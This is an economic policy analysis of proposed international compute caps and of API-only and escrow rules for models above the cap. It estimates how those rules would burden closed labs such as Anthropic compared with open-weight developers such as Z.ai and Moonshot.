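# How restricted-use rules for large AI models burden open-weight developers and countries unequally

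## The proposed rules and the models they cover

Developers train a large AI model by running an enormous number of calculations that adjust it bit by bit until it performs well on its training data. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have drafted international agreements that would limit how much calculation anyone may use to train a single model. Drafters must also decide what happens to models that already exceed the limit when the agreement takes effect. One option is to allow only restricted use of them, for instance by letting people send questions to the developer's servers but not download the model. This would change little for firms that already sell their models that way, but firms that give their models away for download would have to stop, which would affect both the countries that host those firms and the countries that rely on their models.

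### Training compute and the cap

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to make a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP per second is a different measure, the speed of a chip. Sixteen H100s, data-centre chips made by Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that these chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24 (a trillion trillion).

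A compute cap is an agreed limit on training compute. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, would rather limit models by what they can do. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas a developer can count FLOP in advance and an inspector can check the count against the chips. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year, so successive models trained just under a fixed cap would be increasingly capable. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore treats a cap as a way to slow progress without stopping it, with the parties raising the cap in steps.

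Governments already use compute thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the two best-known. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to notify the government above 10^26 FLOP. Developers who cross these thresholds take on extra duties but may continue training, whereas a cap makes training above it illegal.

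The proposals count training compute differently. Developers often adapt a finished model with a smaller amount of further training (fine-tuning), or train a small model on the output of a large one (distillation). *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) would add the original model's compute to a fine-tuned model's total, and the larger model's compute to a distilled model's, so a small, cheap model could count as a very large one. Scher and colleagues treat any training on a model that predates the agreement as "post-training", which has its own limit. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) counts 32-bit operations, while the MIRI draft converts to 16-bit ones, so the figure of 10^24 in both does not represent quite the same amount of computation.

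Models above the cap are called over-cap models. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025. Grandfathering means letting over-cap models remain after the cap takes effect, and the cut-off date determines which models qualify. Miotti and Wasil would not grandfather any models. Their proposed treaty would require states to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the threshold. Read literally, this would require every developer of an over-cap model to delete it. Scher and colleagues take nearly the opposite position and would let old models keep running. Restricted-use rules fall between these two positions.

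### Downloading a model and sending it requests

Training produces a file of weights, the numbers that *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes as the parameters defining a model's behaviour. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. An open-weight developer publishes the file. As *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out, people who download it can copy, modify, host and pass on the model out of the developer's sight, so publication is irreversible.

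A closed lab keeps its model's weights private and sells access, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one computer program send requests to another. The customer's text goes to the lab's servers, where the model runs and returns an answer, so the weights never leave the lab. Because every request goes through its servers, the lab can monitor for misuse, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes as a main advantage of closed APIs over published weights. The lab can also cut off a customer or replace the model overnight.

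*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) places release choices on a spectrum, with gated or researcher-only access somewhere in the middle. Some labs also sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets API customers modify a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used such a service to remove a closed model's safety training without holding its weights. Rules therefore need to address separately who may hold a model's weights and who may modify the model.

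### Three restricted-use rules

| | Who holds the weights | Who may run the model | Who may alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights, no restriction | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone with enough chips | Anyone with enough chips |
| API-only | The developer | The developer, on behalf of customers who send requests | The developer, and customers only through services it offers |
| Deposit escrow | The developer, with a copy at a custodian | The developer, as before | The developer, which would have to deposit the new version |
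| Sealed escrow | The custodian alone | Nobody, until agreed conditions hold | Nobody, until agreed conditions hold |

The case for an API-only rule is that use is hard to police. Inspectors can enforce a limit on training by finding a few very large computing jobs, but to police the use of a finished model they need to cover every place where it runs. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest keeping the weights in a small number of physical locations, perhaps the data centre where training took place and a few others. This works only if the weights are safe from theft and rival states can verify that they are. Scher and Thiergart warn that security able to withstand the most capable governments may take many years to build. Drafters would also have to specify whether servers that a developer rents from a cloud company count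 as its own.

Under deposit escrow, the developer continues to serve the model while a custodian, such as an international agency, keeps a copy. The custodian could test that copy or compare it with what the developer is actually serving. *Escrow* is the legal term for property that a third party holds until some condition is met. A second copy also gives thieves a second target. *Proof of retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a way to avoid this risk when the goal is only to ensure that a lab does not lose or delete a model. The lab registers a mathematical fingerprint of the model file and periodically posts a short proof that it still has the file, which never leaves the lab. An auditor would still have to confirm that the fingerprint belongs to the real model and not to a file of zeros.

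Deposit escrow would not by itself limit the spread of models above the cap, because a developer could give the custodian a copy and still publish the same file. The rule would also have to ban publication, which would make it an API-only rule with the added requirement that a custodian hold a copy.

Sealed escrow is by far the harshest of the three rules. The developer gives up its own copies, and the model sits unused until the parties agree to release it. It is hard to prove that no other copy remains. The rule makes no sense for a model whose weights are already public, because a custodian cannot hold the only copies once thousands of people have downloaded the model. The parties would also need to agree on the conditions for release. Finke's discussion of when to raise a compute cap applies fairly well here. Finke considers several options, including a fixed time limit and the consensus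 of an expert council, and recommends a fixed period after which a new organisation, founded at the start, sets the conditions.

### What the published drafts contain

None of the published drafts discussed here spells out a restricted-use tier in full. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) tabulates the enforcement measures in eight proposals, including on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, remote kill-switches for chips and registries of chip locations. No entry concerns who keeps the weights of an existing model, or whether it may run only behind an API. The survey is about controlling hardware and could have missed a custody rule in a treaty's legal terms, so this is limited evidence that the proposals lack one. Other proposals still support the same conclusion. The conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) relies on audits and security requirements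 above a compute threshold. The campaign group PauseAI would permit a model's deployment only once it shows no dangerous capabilities, a test that leaves open who may hold the model.

Parts of the three rules appear in published work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists "structured access", meaning controlled access for a limited set of users, alongside limits on the open release of high-risk models. It rates both as technically ready and calls restrictions on open release essential to most plans for a halt, but it gives each measure only about a line and does not specify who would hold the weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) considers a joint project among allied states, which would either give members access to its model through a central API or send the weights to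 licensed bodies in each country. The closest proposal to sealed escrow is "model locking" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), under which a model's weights stay encrypted until an oversight body grants the key. These last two proposals concern models that do not exist yet. Applying them to models already on the market, which have customers and in some cases public weights, is harder. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that hardware that physically guards weights could let states make verifiable promises about how a model is deployed, and any of the three rules would need something similar.

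The most detailed text is the MIRI draft of November 2025. It has fifteen articles, which MIRI's *Summary* condenses, and its core is a set of compute thresholds:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, no one may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run beforehand, hand over its code and give supervised access to its data, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
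- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without asking.
- On models that predate the agreement, no one may carry out further training above 10^23 FLOP.

An international technical body could adjust these numbers and exempt activities such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Most of the other rules concern chips. States would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s into declared and monitored facilities. They would also track new chips from the factory onwards and ban research that makes training much cheaper.

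The draft contains little about over-cap models. Data centres may go on running them, and Scher and colleagues mention existing versions of ChatGPT as a legitimate use of monitored chips. An over-cap model breaks the draft's rules only if somebody substantially retrains it. Two passages come close to a restricted-use rule. The technical body may demand a copy of a model trained in the monitored band, which resembles a deposit requirement but applies to new models below the cap. According to the commentary, parties could also, if necessary, bar outsiders from using models through APIs, which would restrict who the customers are but not who holds the weights.

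Scher and colleagues left existing models unrestricted because they judged that, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use alone to bring superintelligence much closer. They added that if developers ever trained a model that could substantially automate AI research, an agreement would have to control its use as well as the training of new models. That condition now looks a good deal closer to being met. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reports that progress has sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. If he is right, anyone redrafting the MIRI text today would have trouble leaving over-cap models unrestricted, and some form of API-only or escrow rule would be the natural choice.

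No compute cap is in force as of December 2026, but limits of some kind are being discussed publicly. The last stage of Amodei's plan is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects an outright pause as infeasible and undesirable but welcomes a new US–Chinese hotline for reporting AI incidents. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, 2026).

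If such talks did produce a cap, with an API-only rule for the models already above it, the rule would be worded the same for everyone. Suppose two firms trained comparable models in the same year, and one sells access from its own servers while the other publishes its weights. The first could comply by continuing what it already does, but the second would have to stop publishing its weights, which is how its models reach users. How much more would the rule burden the second firm, and the countries that depend on it, than the first?

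## What the rules would cost a closed lab

In October 2026 Anthropic, the closed lab that makes Claude, filed to sell shares to the public, disclosing details of its finances. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion. Customers who pay by usage supplied 79% of that and subscribers 21%, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra. OpenAI also sells subscriptions and usage. Its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) is above $40 billion, and Anthropic's is above $65 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026).

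An API-only rule and deposit escrow would let both kinds of sale continue, and sealed escrow would end them.

### An API-only rule

The burden of an API-only rule on a closed lab would come from the conditions inspectors attach to API sales and from copies of the model outside the lab's service.

Inspectors would want the lab to know who its customers are and to turn some of them away. Labs already do this to a degree. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies even to people who reach Claude through a cloud company or reseller, and the company can suspend anyone it suspects of breaking it. But the existing checks miss a good deal. Stout's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese labs had drawn more than 16 million exchanges out of Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Stricter checks would reduce sales. Anthropic estimates that customers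 who broke its rules supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and it expects tighter enforcement to slow its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). That share is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, though the rule would not be responsible for the whole loss, since Anthropic has its own reasons to remove these customers.

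The cost of logging is harder to estimate. Some customers want a guarantee that the provider keeps no record of what they send, and a lab that had to keep logs for inspectors could no longer offer one. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists data-retention issues with Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models, among the reasons for a disappointing third quarter. It also lists several unpopular releases and a strong competing model, so the evidence is thin. Still, according to Sacra, some American firms that host the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 offer it with zero data retention, presumably because some buyers ask for it. Anthropic also warns in its filing that access controls and compliance duties could shrink its market (Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*).

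The largest cost concerns the copies of a model that cloud companies may run. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their own marketplaces, which supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). The share at stake is at most 48%, because some marketplace customers may have their requests answered on servers that Anthropic operates. The figure also depends on accounting, since Anthropic counts the full price the customer pays, including the cloud company's cut, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of certain sales. Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025, according to 龙's Chinese-language article *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. If Anthropic left out that cut, the marketplaces' share would be about 44%.

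How much of this the lab would lose depends on how drafters define a server that the developer controls:

- If a cloud company may run the model under the developer's supervision, the lab loses almost nothing.
- If the developer must operate the servers itself but may rent them, the lab has to persuade marketplace customers to buy from it directly. Some will not, because they already have a purchasing contract with Amazon or Google.
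- If the developer must own the servers, Anthropic could hardly sell Claude at all. As Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, explains, cloud providers own the data centres and chips on which its models run. The company is building dedicated infrastructure of its own, but that will take years to replace what it rents.

A rival government might push for ownership precisely because of the damage it would do.

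Some customers want the model on their own premises. In 2025, OpenAI announced that it would run one of its models on a supercomputer at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory. An API-only rule would end such installations, because they put the weights on the customer's machines, unless it made an exception for governments. They probably earn little compared with ordinary sales, but the agencies that use them might lobby hard to keep them. Fine-tuning by customers doesn't release any weights, but drafters could still ban it because it can weaken a model's safety training. Customers who need a specialised model might then switch to a smaller open-weight one below the cap.

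### Deposit escrow

Under deposit escrow, the lab goes on selling as before, but it pays for custody, exposes its trade secrets and runs a higher risk of theft. Custody is more a nuisance than a serious expense. It requires secure storage and a new deposit each time the lab releases a new version, which can be every few weeks.

Trade secrets are a bigger worry. Anyone who can examine the weights learns the model's size and architecture, which a competitor can use to estimate what it costs to run. A custodian that wanted to test the model would also need the lab's software for running it. If the custodian were an international agency, some of its staff would come from countries with competing labs. Anthropic already has some exposure of this kind, because the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, as 龙 notes, while selling competing models. But Amazon had put $18 billion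 into Anthropic by the middle of 2026, so it has a strong reason to protect the company's value, and an international custodian would have no such stake.

Cryptography may eventually reduce the exposure. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that lets an outsider verify that an answer came from a particular model without seeing its weights. An inspector could use something like it to confirm that the lab is serving the model it registered, which is one of the reasons for holding a copy of the weights. It would not help a custodian test the model for dangerous abilities. Anthropic calls the work intermediate research and has no plans to deploy it.

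A thief who took the custodian's copy could sell or publish the model, and the lab would permanently lose exclusive control of it. Normally, a stolen model loses much of its value within a year because better ones replace it. Under a compute cap, nobody may train a successor with more compute, so a stolen over-cap model would stay valuable for longer.

### Sealed escrow

Sealed escrow takes away all of the model's revenue, but the lab still has to pay its bills. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and it owes much of that even if its customers use very little. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. The company's $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments would cover nearly two years of payments at that rate, not counting salaries. It could try to rent out the idle chips, but every other lab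 would be trying to do the same.

The lab could sell a smaller model trained under the cap, but customers might have to wait a long time for one as good as the larger model. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed by two-thirds each year, it would take about four years before a developer could stay under the MIRI draft's limit and match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times that limit. The wait would be longer if the agreement also banned research into ways to train with less compute, as the MIRI draft does.

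Sealed escrow would also reverse the usual pattern of who gains from the rules. It cannot cover over-cap models whose weights are already public, so those would stay in use while closed models were sealed. Most of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and some would switch to the public models.

### The costs side by side

Suppose a closed lab earns $100 a year from one over-cap model, of which $48 comes through cloud marketplaces. Running the model for customers costs 15% of revenue, which is roughly Anthropic's figure for the first half of 2026 ($2.4 billion out of $16.3 billion). The cloud companies keep 16% of what they sell. The other assumptions are guesses:

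- Under an API-only rule, user checks cost the lab 5% of its sales, and logging and inspection cost $2.
- If cloud partners may not hold copies, half of the marketplace customers buy directly from the lab and the other half leave.
- Custody costs $1 under either kind of escrow.
- Deposit escrow adds a 2% yearly chance of a theft that halves the lab's earnings from the model, which comes to about $1 a year on average.

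| Rule | Revenue | Running the model and cloud commissions | Compliance, custody and theft | Left for research, staff and profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $100 | $23 | $0 | $77 |
| API-only, cloud partners keep copies | $95 | $22 | $2 | $71 |
| API-only, cloud partners may not hold copies | $72 | $11 | $2 | $59 |
| Deposit escrow | $100 | $23 | $2 | $75 |
| Sealed escrow | $0 | $0 | $1 | –$1 |

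Only deposit escrow would cost closed labs little, because it lets them keep their weights private. Even with a 10% yearly chance of theft, a lab using it would keep about $72.

The row in which cloud partners may not hold copies is the least certain. If every marketplace customer moved to the lab's own service, the lab would keep $79, slightly more than with no rule, because it would stop paying commissions. If none moved, it would keep $40. Customers buy through Amazon or Google partly for convenience, so many would probably switch to the lab's service to keep using a model they depended on, but that is also a guess.

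### What a closed lab would gain

The lab would also benefit from the rules, because it would face less competition from models that anyone can download. Stout argues that open-weight models hold prices down, and the market shows signs of this. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and American hosting firms now sell access to it in competition with Claude. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier Kimi model, which gave Cursor more control over its costs than buying from a closed lab.

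*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. In the example above, a lab would need to raise prices by about 7% to get back to $77 under the milder API-only rule, assuming no customers left, and by about 2% under deposit escrow. Reversing one quarter's price cuts like Anthropic's would therefore cover roughly half the cost of the API-only rule and the full cost of deposit escrow.

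Open-weight models create only part of that pressure. OpenAI has also been cutting its API prices aggressively, and an API-only rule would not stop those cuts. The rule also would not recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the gain would come mostly from keeping the weights of new over-cap models unpublished.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, describes this kind of advantage. A firm can profit by making its competitors' business more expensive if the price it can charge rises by more than its own costs do. Unlike a firm that undercuts its competitors, it does not have to drive them out or sell at a loss for years in the hope of recovering the money later.

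A well-known example is *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, an American coal industry dispute that reached the Supreme Court in 1965. Small mining companies complained that the large ones had agreed with the miners' union on a high wage for the whole industry. The wage was the same for everybody, but it hurt the large mines less because they had more machinery and used less labour per ton of coal. An API-only rule would similarly hurt firms that publish weights more than closed labs. However, a small mine could at least pay the higher wage, whereas no payment would let an open-weight developer go on publishing an over-cap model.

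### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when regulated firms bend the rules to their own advantage. Stout calls proposals to ban open-weight models in the United States regulatory capture, arguing that a ban would give a few American firms a "legally protected moat". An international rule would protect them in more markets than an American ban. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, has accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban but conceded that one would shield it from competition, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

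The fact that closed labs would benefit from these rules does not prove a motive. Most safety rules favour firms that already comply, as a hygiene law favours restaurants with clean kitchens. Closed labs did not write the proposals for a compute cap. Those came from MIRI and PauseAI, which sell no models, and the MIRI draft would also stop closed labs from training new models above the cap. The labs do not act together either. Google and OpenAI would gain from the same protection as Anthropic, but both signed an industry letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Their signatures are weaker evidence than they seem, because both firms at first held back and both publish some smaller open-weight models.

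Motive still matters to the rule's drafters, because they will depend on closed labs for technical advice. Antitrust law offers them little protection, at least in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in *Pennington* that firms may lobby the government together even when they intend to eliminate competitors. Drafters can better judge a lab's motive by the details it asks for. A lab that mainly wanted protection from competitors would support an API-only rule that let cloud partners keep their copies, and would resist strict user checks. Opposition to sealed escrow would be much weaker evidence, because a lab that cared only about safety might also think it excessive to lock up a model that millions of people use.

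## How open-weight developers earn money and what the rules would take away

Open-weight developers give away their model weights, which closed labs keep private, so they have to earn money from other things connected with the model. An API-only rule would end some of these sources of income but not others, and developers depend on them to very different degrees.

Good figures exist for two companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, because both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and have to publish accounts. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, makes the GLM models, and MiniMax makes language models and a video generator. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, has reportedly applied to list in Hong Kong too, but the application is confidential (TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026)), so its figures come from investors and unnamed insiders.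 DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France are private, and neither publishes a breakdown of its revenue.

### The developer's own service

Most open-weight developers sell access to their models from their own servers, as closed labs do. Customers pay even though the weights are free, because a large model is expensive to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights in a 1.56-terabyte file. Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026) cites analysts who expect few customers to run it on their own machines.

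Z.ai had revenue of 954 million yuan (about $142 million) in the first half of 2026, 86.5% of it from its API platform (Z.ai, *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, 2026). MiniMax had revenue of $116.6 million in the same period, 63.4% of it from its API platform and business services and the rest from its own apps, such as the video generator Hailuo AI (MiniMax, *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, 2026).

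Moonshot's annualised revenue passed $300 million in mid-June, with more than 70% coming from its API (李 (2026), *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%*). By August, after K3 came out, it exceeded $1 billion, and the company was aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year (杨 (2026), *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入*, relaying Bloomberg). DeepSeek also publishes its weights and charges very little for its API. 李 (2026), in the commentary *在K3爆火之际，来聊聊Kimi的商业化前景*, judges that this brings DeepSeek many users but not much money.

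An API-only rule would leave this income in place and might even increase it, because other companies could no longer host the same weights. When Moonshot published K3, seven providers were already selling it through the marketplace OpenRouter (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text by which providers bill). Since the other hosts were hardly undercutting Moonshot, it would gain mostly from extra customers. Z.ai's average API price roughly doubled between the start of 2026 and late August, even though its weights are free.

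It is less clear that Moonshot could serve those extra customers. Demand for K3 was so high at launch that the company ran short of computing capacity and temporarily stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. When the weights are public, other hosts can serve the overflow on their own chips. Some foreign companies would also refuse to send their data to servers that a Beijing company controls, and can use Kimi now only because an American firm hosts it. These companies may be a minority, since MiniMax earned 60.8% of its revenue outside mainland China, but part of that came from consumer apps, whose users probably worry less than a bank does about where their data goes.

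### Installing models for customers

A customer with sensitive data may want to run the model on its own machines, which is called on-premise deployment. The published weights are free to download, so the customer pays for help fitting the model to its data and software, controlling what each employee can see, and making the model run well on its chips. Z.ai says that large enterprises and public institutions in particular want on-premise deployment.

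On-premise work supplied 84.8% of Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2025 and 73.7% over the whole year, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it supplied 13.5%. The share fell mainly because API revenue grew 28-fold in a year, but on-premise revenue also dropped, from 162 million to 129 million yuan. Z.ai says it deliberately cut back on selling software licences for on-premise models because a licence brings in money only once, while API sales bring it in continuously.

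On-premise work was more profitable, however. In the first half of 2026, Z.ai's gross margin, the share of sales left after the cost of delivering them, was 24.6% on its API. Subtracting the API's gross profit from the company's total leaves about 49 million yuan for on-premise work, a margin of 38%. On-premise work made up only 13.5% of Z.ai's sales in that period but about 19% of its gross profit. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives an on-premise margin of 59%.

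An API-only rule would end this business for models trained above the cap. The developer could still install a smaller model trained below the cap, and some of Z.ai's customers may already be using one, so the rule would not necessarily put the whole 13.5% at risk.

The rule would also apply to models that nobody can download. When Mistral released Mistral Medium 3 in 2025, it kept the weights private but offered to install the model on business customers' own servers. Mistral sells heavily to European companies and governments that want to keep control of their data, so it could lose more from this part of the rule than Z.ai.

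### Licence and hosting fees

Developers often attach conditions to the weights they publish. When Mistral published Mistral Large 2 in 2024, anyone could use it for research, but a business that wanted to run its own copy had to buy a licence. Moonshot has moved in a similar direction. Its 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only that very large commercial users display the model's name. Under the K3 licence, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates together have revenue above $20 million over twelve months.

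In August 2026 Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they would earn from K3, and it had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms, according to Reuters. The talks with the American companies were at an early stage, and they had not yet settled how to audit the number of tokens the hosts process. Moonshot can't easily check that number because the model runs on the hosts' servers. Alibaba was also seeking a share of revenue from major users of its new open model.

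A hosting fee is attractive to a developer because the host pays for the chips. With a 30% fee, Moonshot would keep 30 cents of every dollar customers spent on K3 at Amazon, at almost no cost to itself. Z.ai keeps about 25 cents of every dollar customers spend on its own API, after paying to run the model. Moonshot's costs may be lower than Z.ai's, and Moonshot may have to settle for less than 30%. Still, a developer with good hosting deals would gain little by serving its hosts' customers itself, even if all of them moved.

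Whether an API-only rule ended these fees would depend on whether it let cloud companies run a model on the developer's behalf, which also matters a lot to Anthropic. If the rule allowed this for Claude, Moonshot could ask for the same terms. If it got them, it would keep its deals with large hosts and lose only the public download. But the American government might not accept a Beijing company supervising servers in Amazon's data centres. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist, and American officials have accused it of copying from one of Anthropic's models, which Moonshot denies.

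### Selling something that goes with the model

Some companies publish models to sell something else. Economists call two products complements when a lower price for one makes people buy more of the other. Printers and ink are complements, so a company that sells ink benefits when printers are cheap. The programmer Joel Spolsky applied this to software firms in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), writing that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements."

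Alibaba's cloud business rents out computing power, and its free Qwen models give people a reason to rent it. An API-only rule would let Alibaba keep serving Qwen from its own data centres, since it clearly controls those servers. It would lose customers who rent its machines to run versions of Qwen they have altered themselves, unless it offered to make the changes for them. Alibaba would still be better placed than Moonshot, which depends on other companies' clouds to reach most large businesses.

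Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models and sells the chips that most models run on, so it gains customers when more companies run their own models. An API-only rule would not reduce AI use much, so total demand for chips might stay about the same. But a few large operators would buy a larger share of the chips, and some of them, including Google and Amazon, design their own. Nvidia would probably lose some sales and bargaining power, though it could reduce the loss by publishing good models below the cap.

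A chip maker can also benefit from a model that another company publishes. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, Huawei announced that the model would run on its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Any Chinese company that wants to run K3.1 Pro in its own data centre is now a possible customer for Huawei. Under an API-only rule, Huawei could sell chips for this model only to Moonshot or any host it was allowed to use.

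### Users, staff and investors

A free download earns nothing by itself, but it makes a developer known. Z.ai argues that open weights distribute its models widely, so users test them on real tasks and this helps it improve them. Publication also helps with hiring, since researchers can show people their work, although nobody has measured how much this is worth.

These companies currently depend more on investors than on customers. Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than eight times its gross profit of 252 million. MiniMax spent $297 million against a gross profit of $21 million. Both cover the difference mostly with money they have raised. If a rule cut Z.ai's gross profit by 30%, it would lose about 75 million yuan, or 3.5% of its research budget. It would hurt Z.ai far more if investors concluded that a developer that could no longer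 publish its best models had no future.

Moonshot's fundraising in July 2026 suggests that openness impresses investors, but perhaps less than the model itself does. The company set out to raise $1 billion to $2 billion and raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose title gives the valuation in Singapore dollars. Moonshot put its K3 model on sale on 17 July and published the weights on 27 July. *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) reported on 22 July that the company was closing a round at a valuation of $31.5 billion and lining up another at up to $50 billion. Investors were therefore competing to put money in before anybody could download the model. But they knew Moonshot had promised to release the weights, so the episode does not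 show what they would have paid for a closed K3.

### What the escrow rules would do

The table shows how an API-only rule or sealed escrow would affect each source of income if the model is above the cap and nobody outside the developer has the weights yet.

| Source of income | API-only rule | Sealed escrow |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own API and apps | Leaves it | Ends it |
| Installation on customers' machines | Ends it | Ends it |
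| Licence and hosting fees | Ends them, unless cloud partners may keep copies | Ends them |
| Cloud computing | Leaves most of it | Shrinks it, since customers would rent machines only for smaller models |
| Chips | Shrinks sales, probably by a little | Shrinks sales |
| Users, staff and investors that downloads attract | Shrinks it | Ends it |

Sealed escrow cannot cover weights that are already public, so the parties would have to either ban everyone from running such a model or leave it alone. They could enforce a ban against large hosts but hardly against everyone. If they left these models alone, developers that had already published a strong one would have a good reason to support sealed escrow, because it would shut down their closed rivals.

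Deposit escrow on its own would place almost no burden on an open-weight developer, since a closed lab's worries about trade secrets and theft hardly matter when the weights are on a public website. If the rule also banned publication, the developer would lose the same things as under an API-only rule.

### Two worked examples

Z.ai's revenue split changed so quickly that its accounts provide both examples. Suppose one developer earns $85 from its API and $15 from on-premise work, close to Z.ai's split in the first half of 2026, and another earns $15 from its API and $85 from on-premise work, close to Z.ai's split a year earlier. The API has a gross margin of 25%, and on-premise work has a margin of 50%, between the 38% and 59% calculated above.

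User checks cost 5% of API sales, logging and inspection cost $2, and custody costs $1, as in the closed lab's example. Half of the on-premise customers move to the API and spend the same amount there, and the other half leave.

| | Mostly API | Mostly on-premise |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit with no rule | $29 | $46 |
| API sales under an API-only rule | $88 | $57 |
| Gross profit under an API-only rule, after compliance | $20 | $12 |
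| Result under sealed escrow | –$1 | –$1 |

The API-only rule costs the first developer about 30% of its gross profit and the second about 74%. These figures are based on half of the on-premise customers moving to the API, which is probably generous because they chose on-premise work to keep their data in-house. If none moved, the first developer would be left with $18 and the second with less than $2. If all moved, each would have $22 to $23. For the second developer, that is only half of what it started with, because API sales are less profitable.

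The closed lab in the earlier example lost 8% under an API-only rule that let cloud partners keep their copies, and 23% under one that did not. Under the stricter rule, the developer that relies on its API is therefore not much worse off than a closed lab, but the one that relies on on-premise work is much worse off.

The examples leave out customers who now use the model through other hosts and would have to buy from the developer instead. To make up its whole loss from these customers, the first developer would need about $35 in new API sales, which is plausible for a popular model if the developer has enough chips. The second would need about $136, more than twice the API sales it would otherwise have under the rule.

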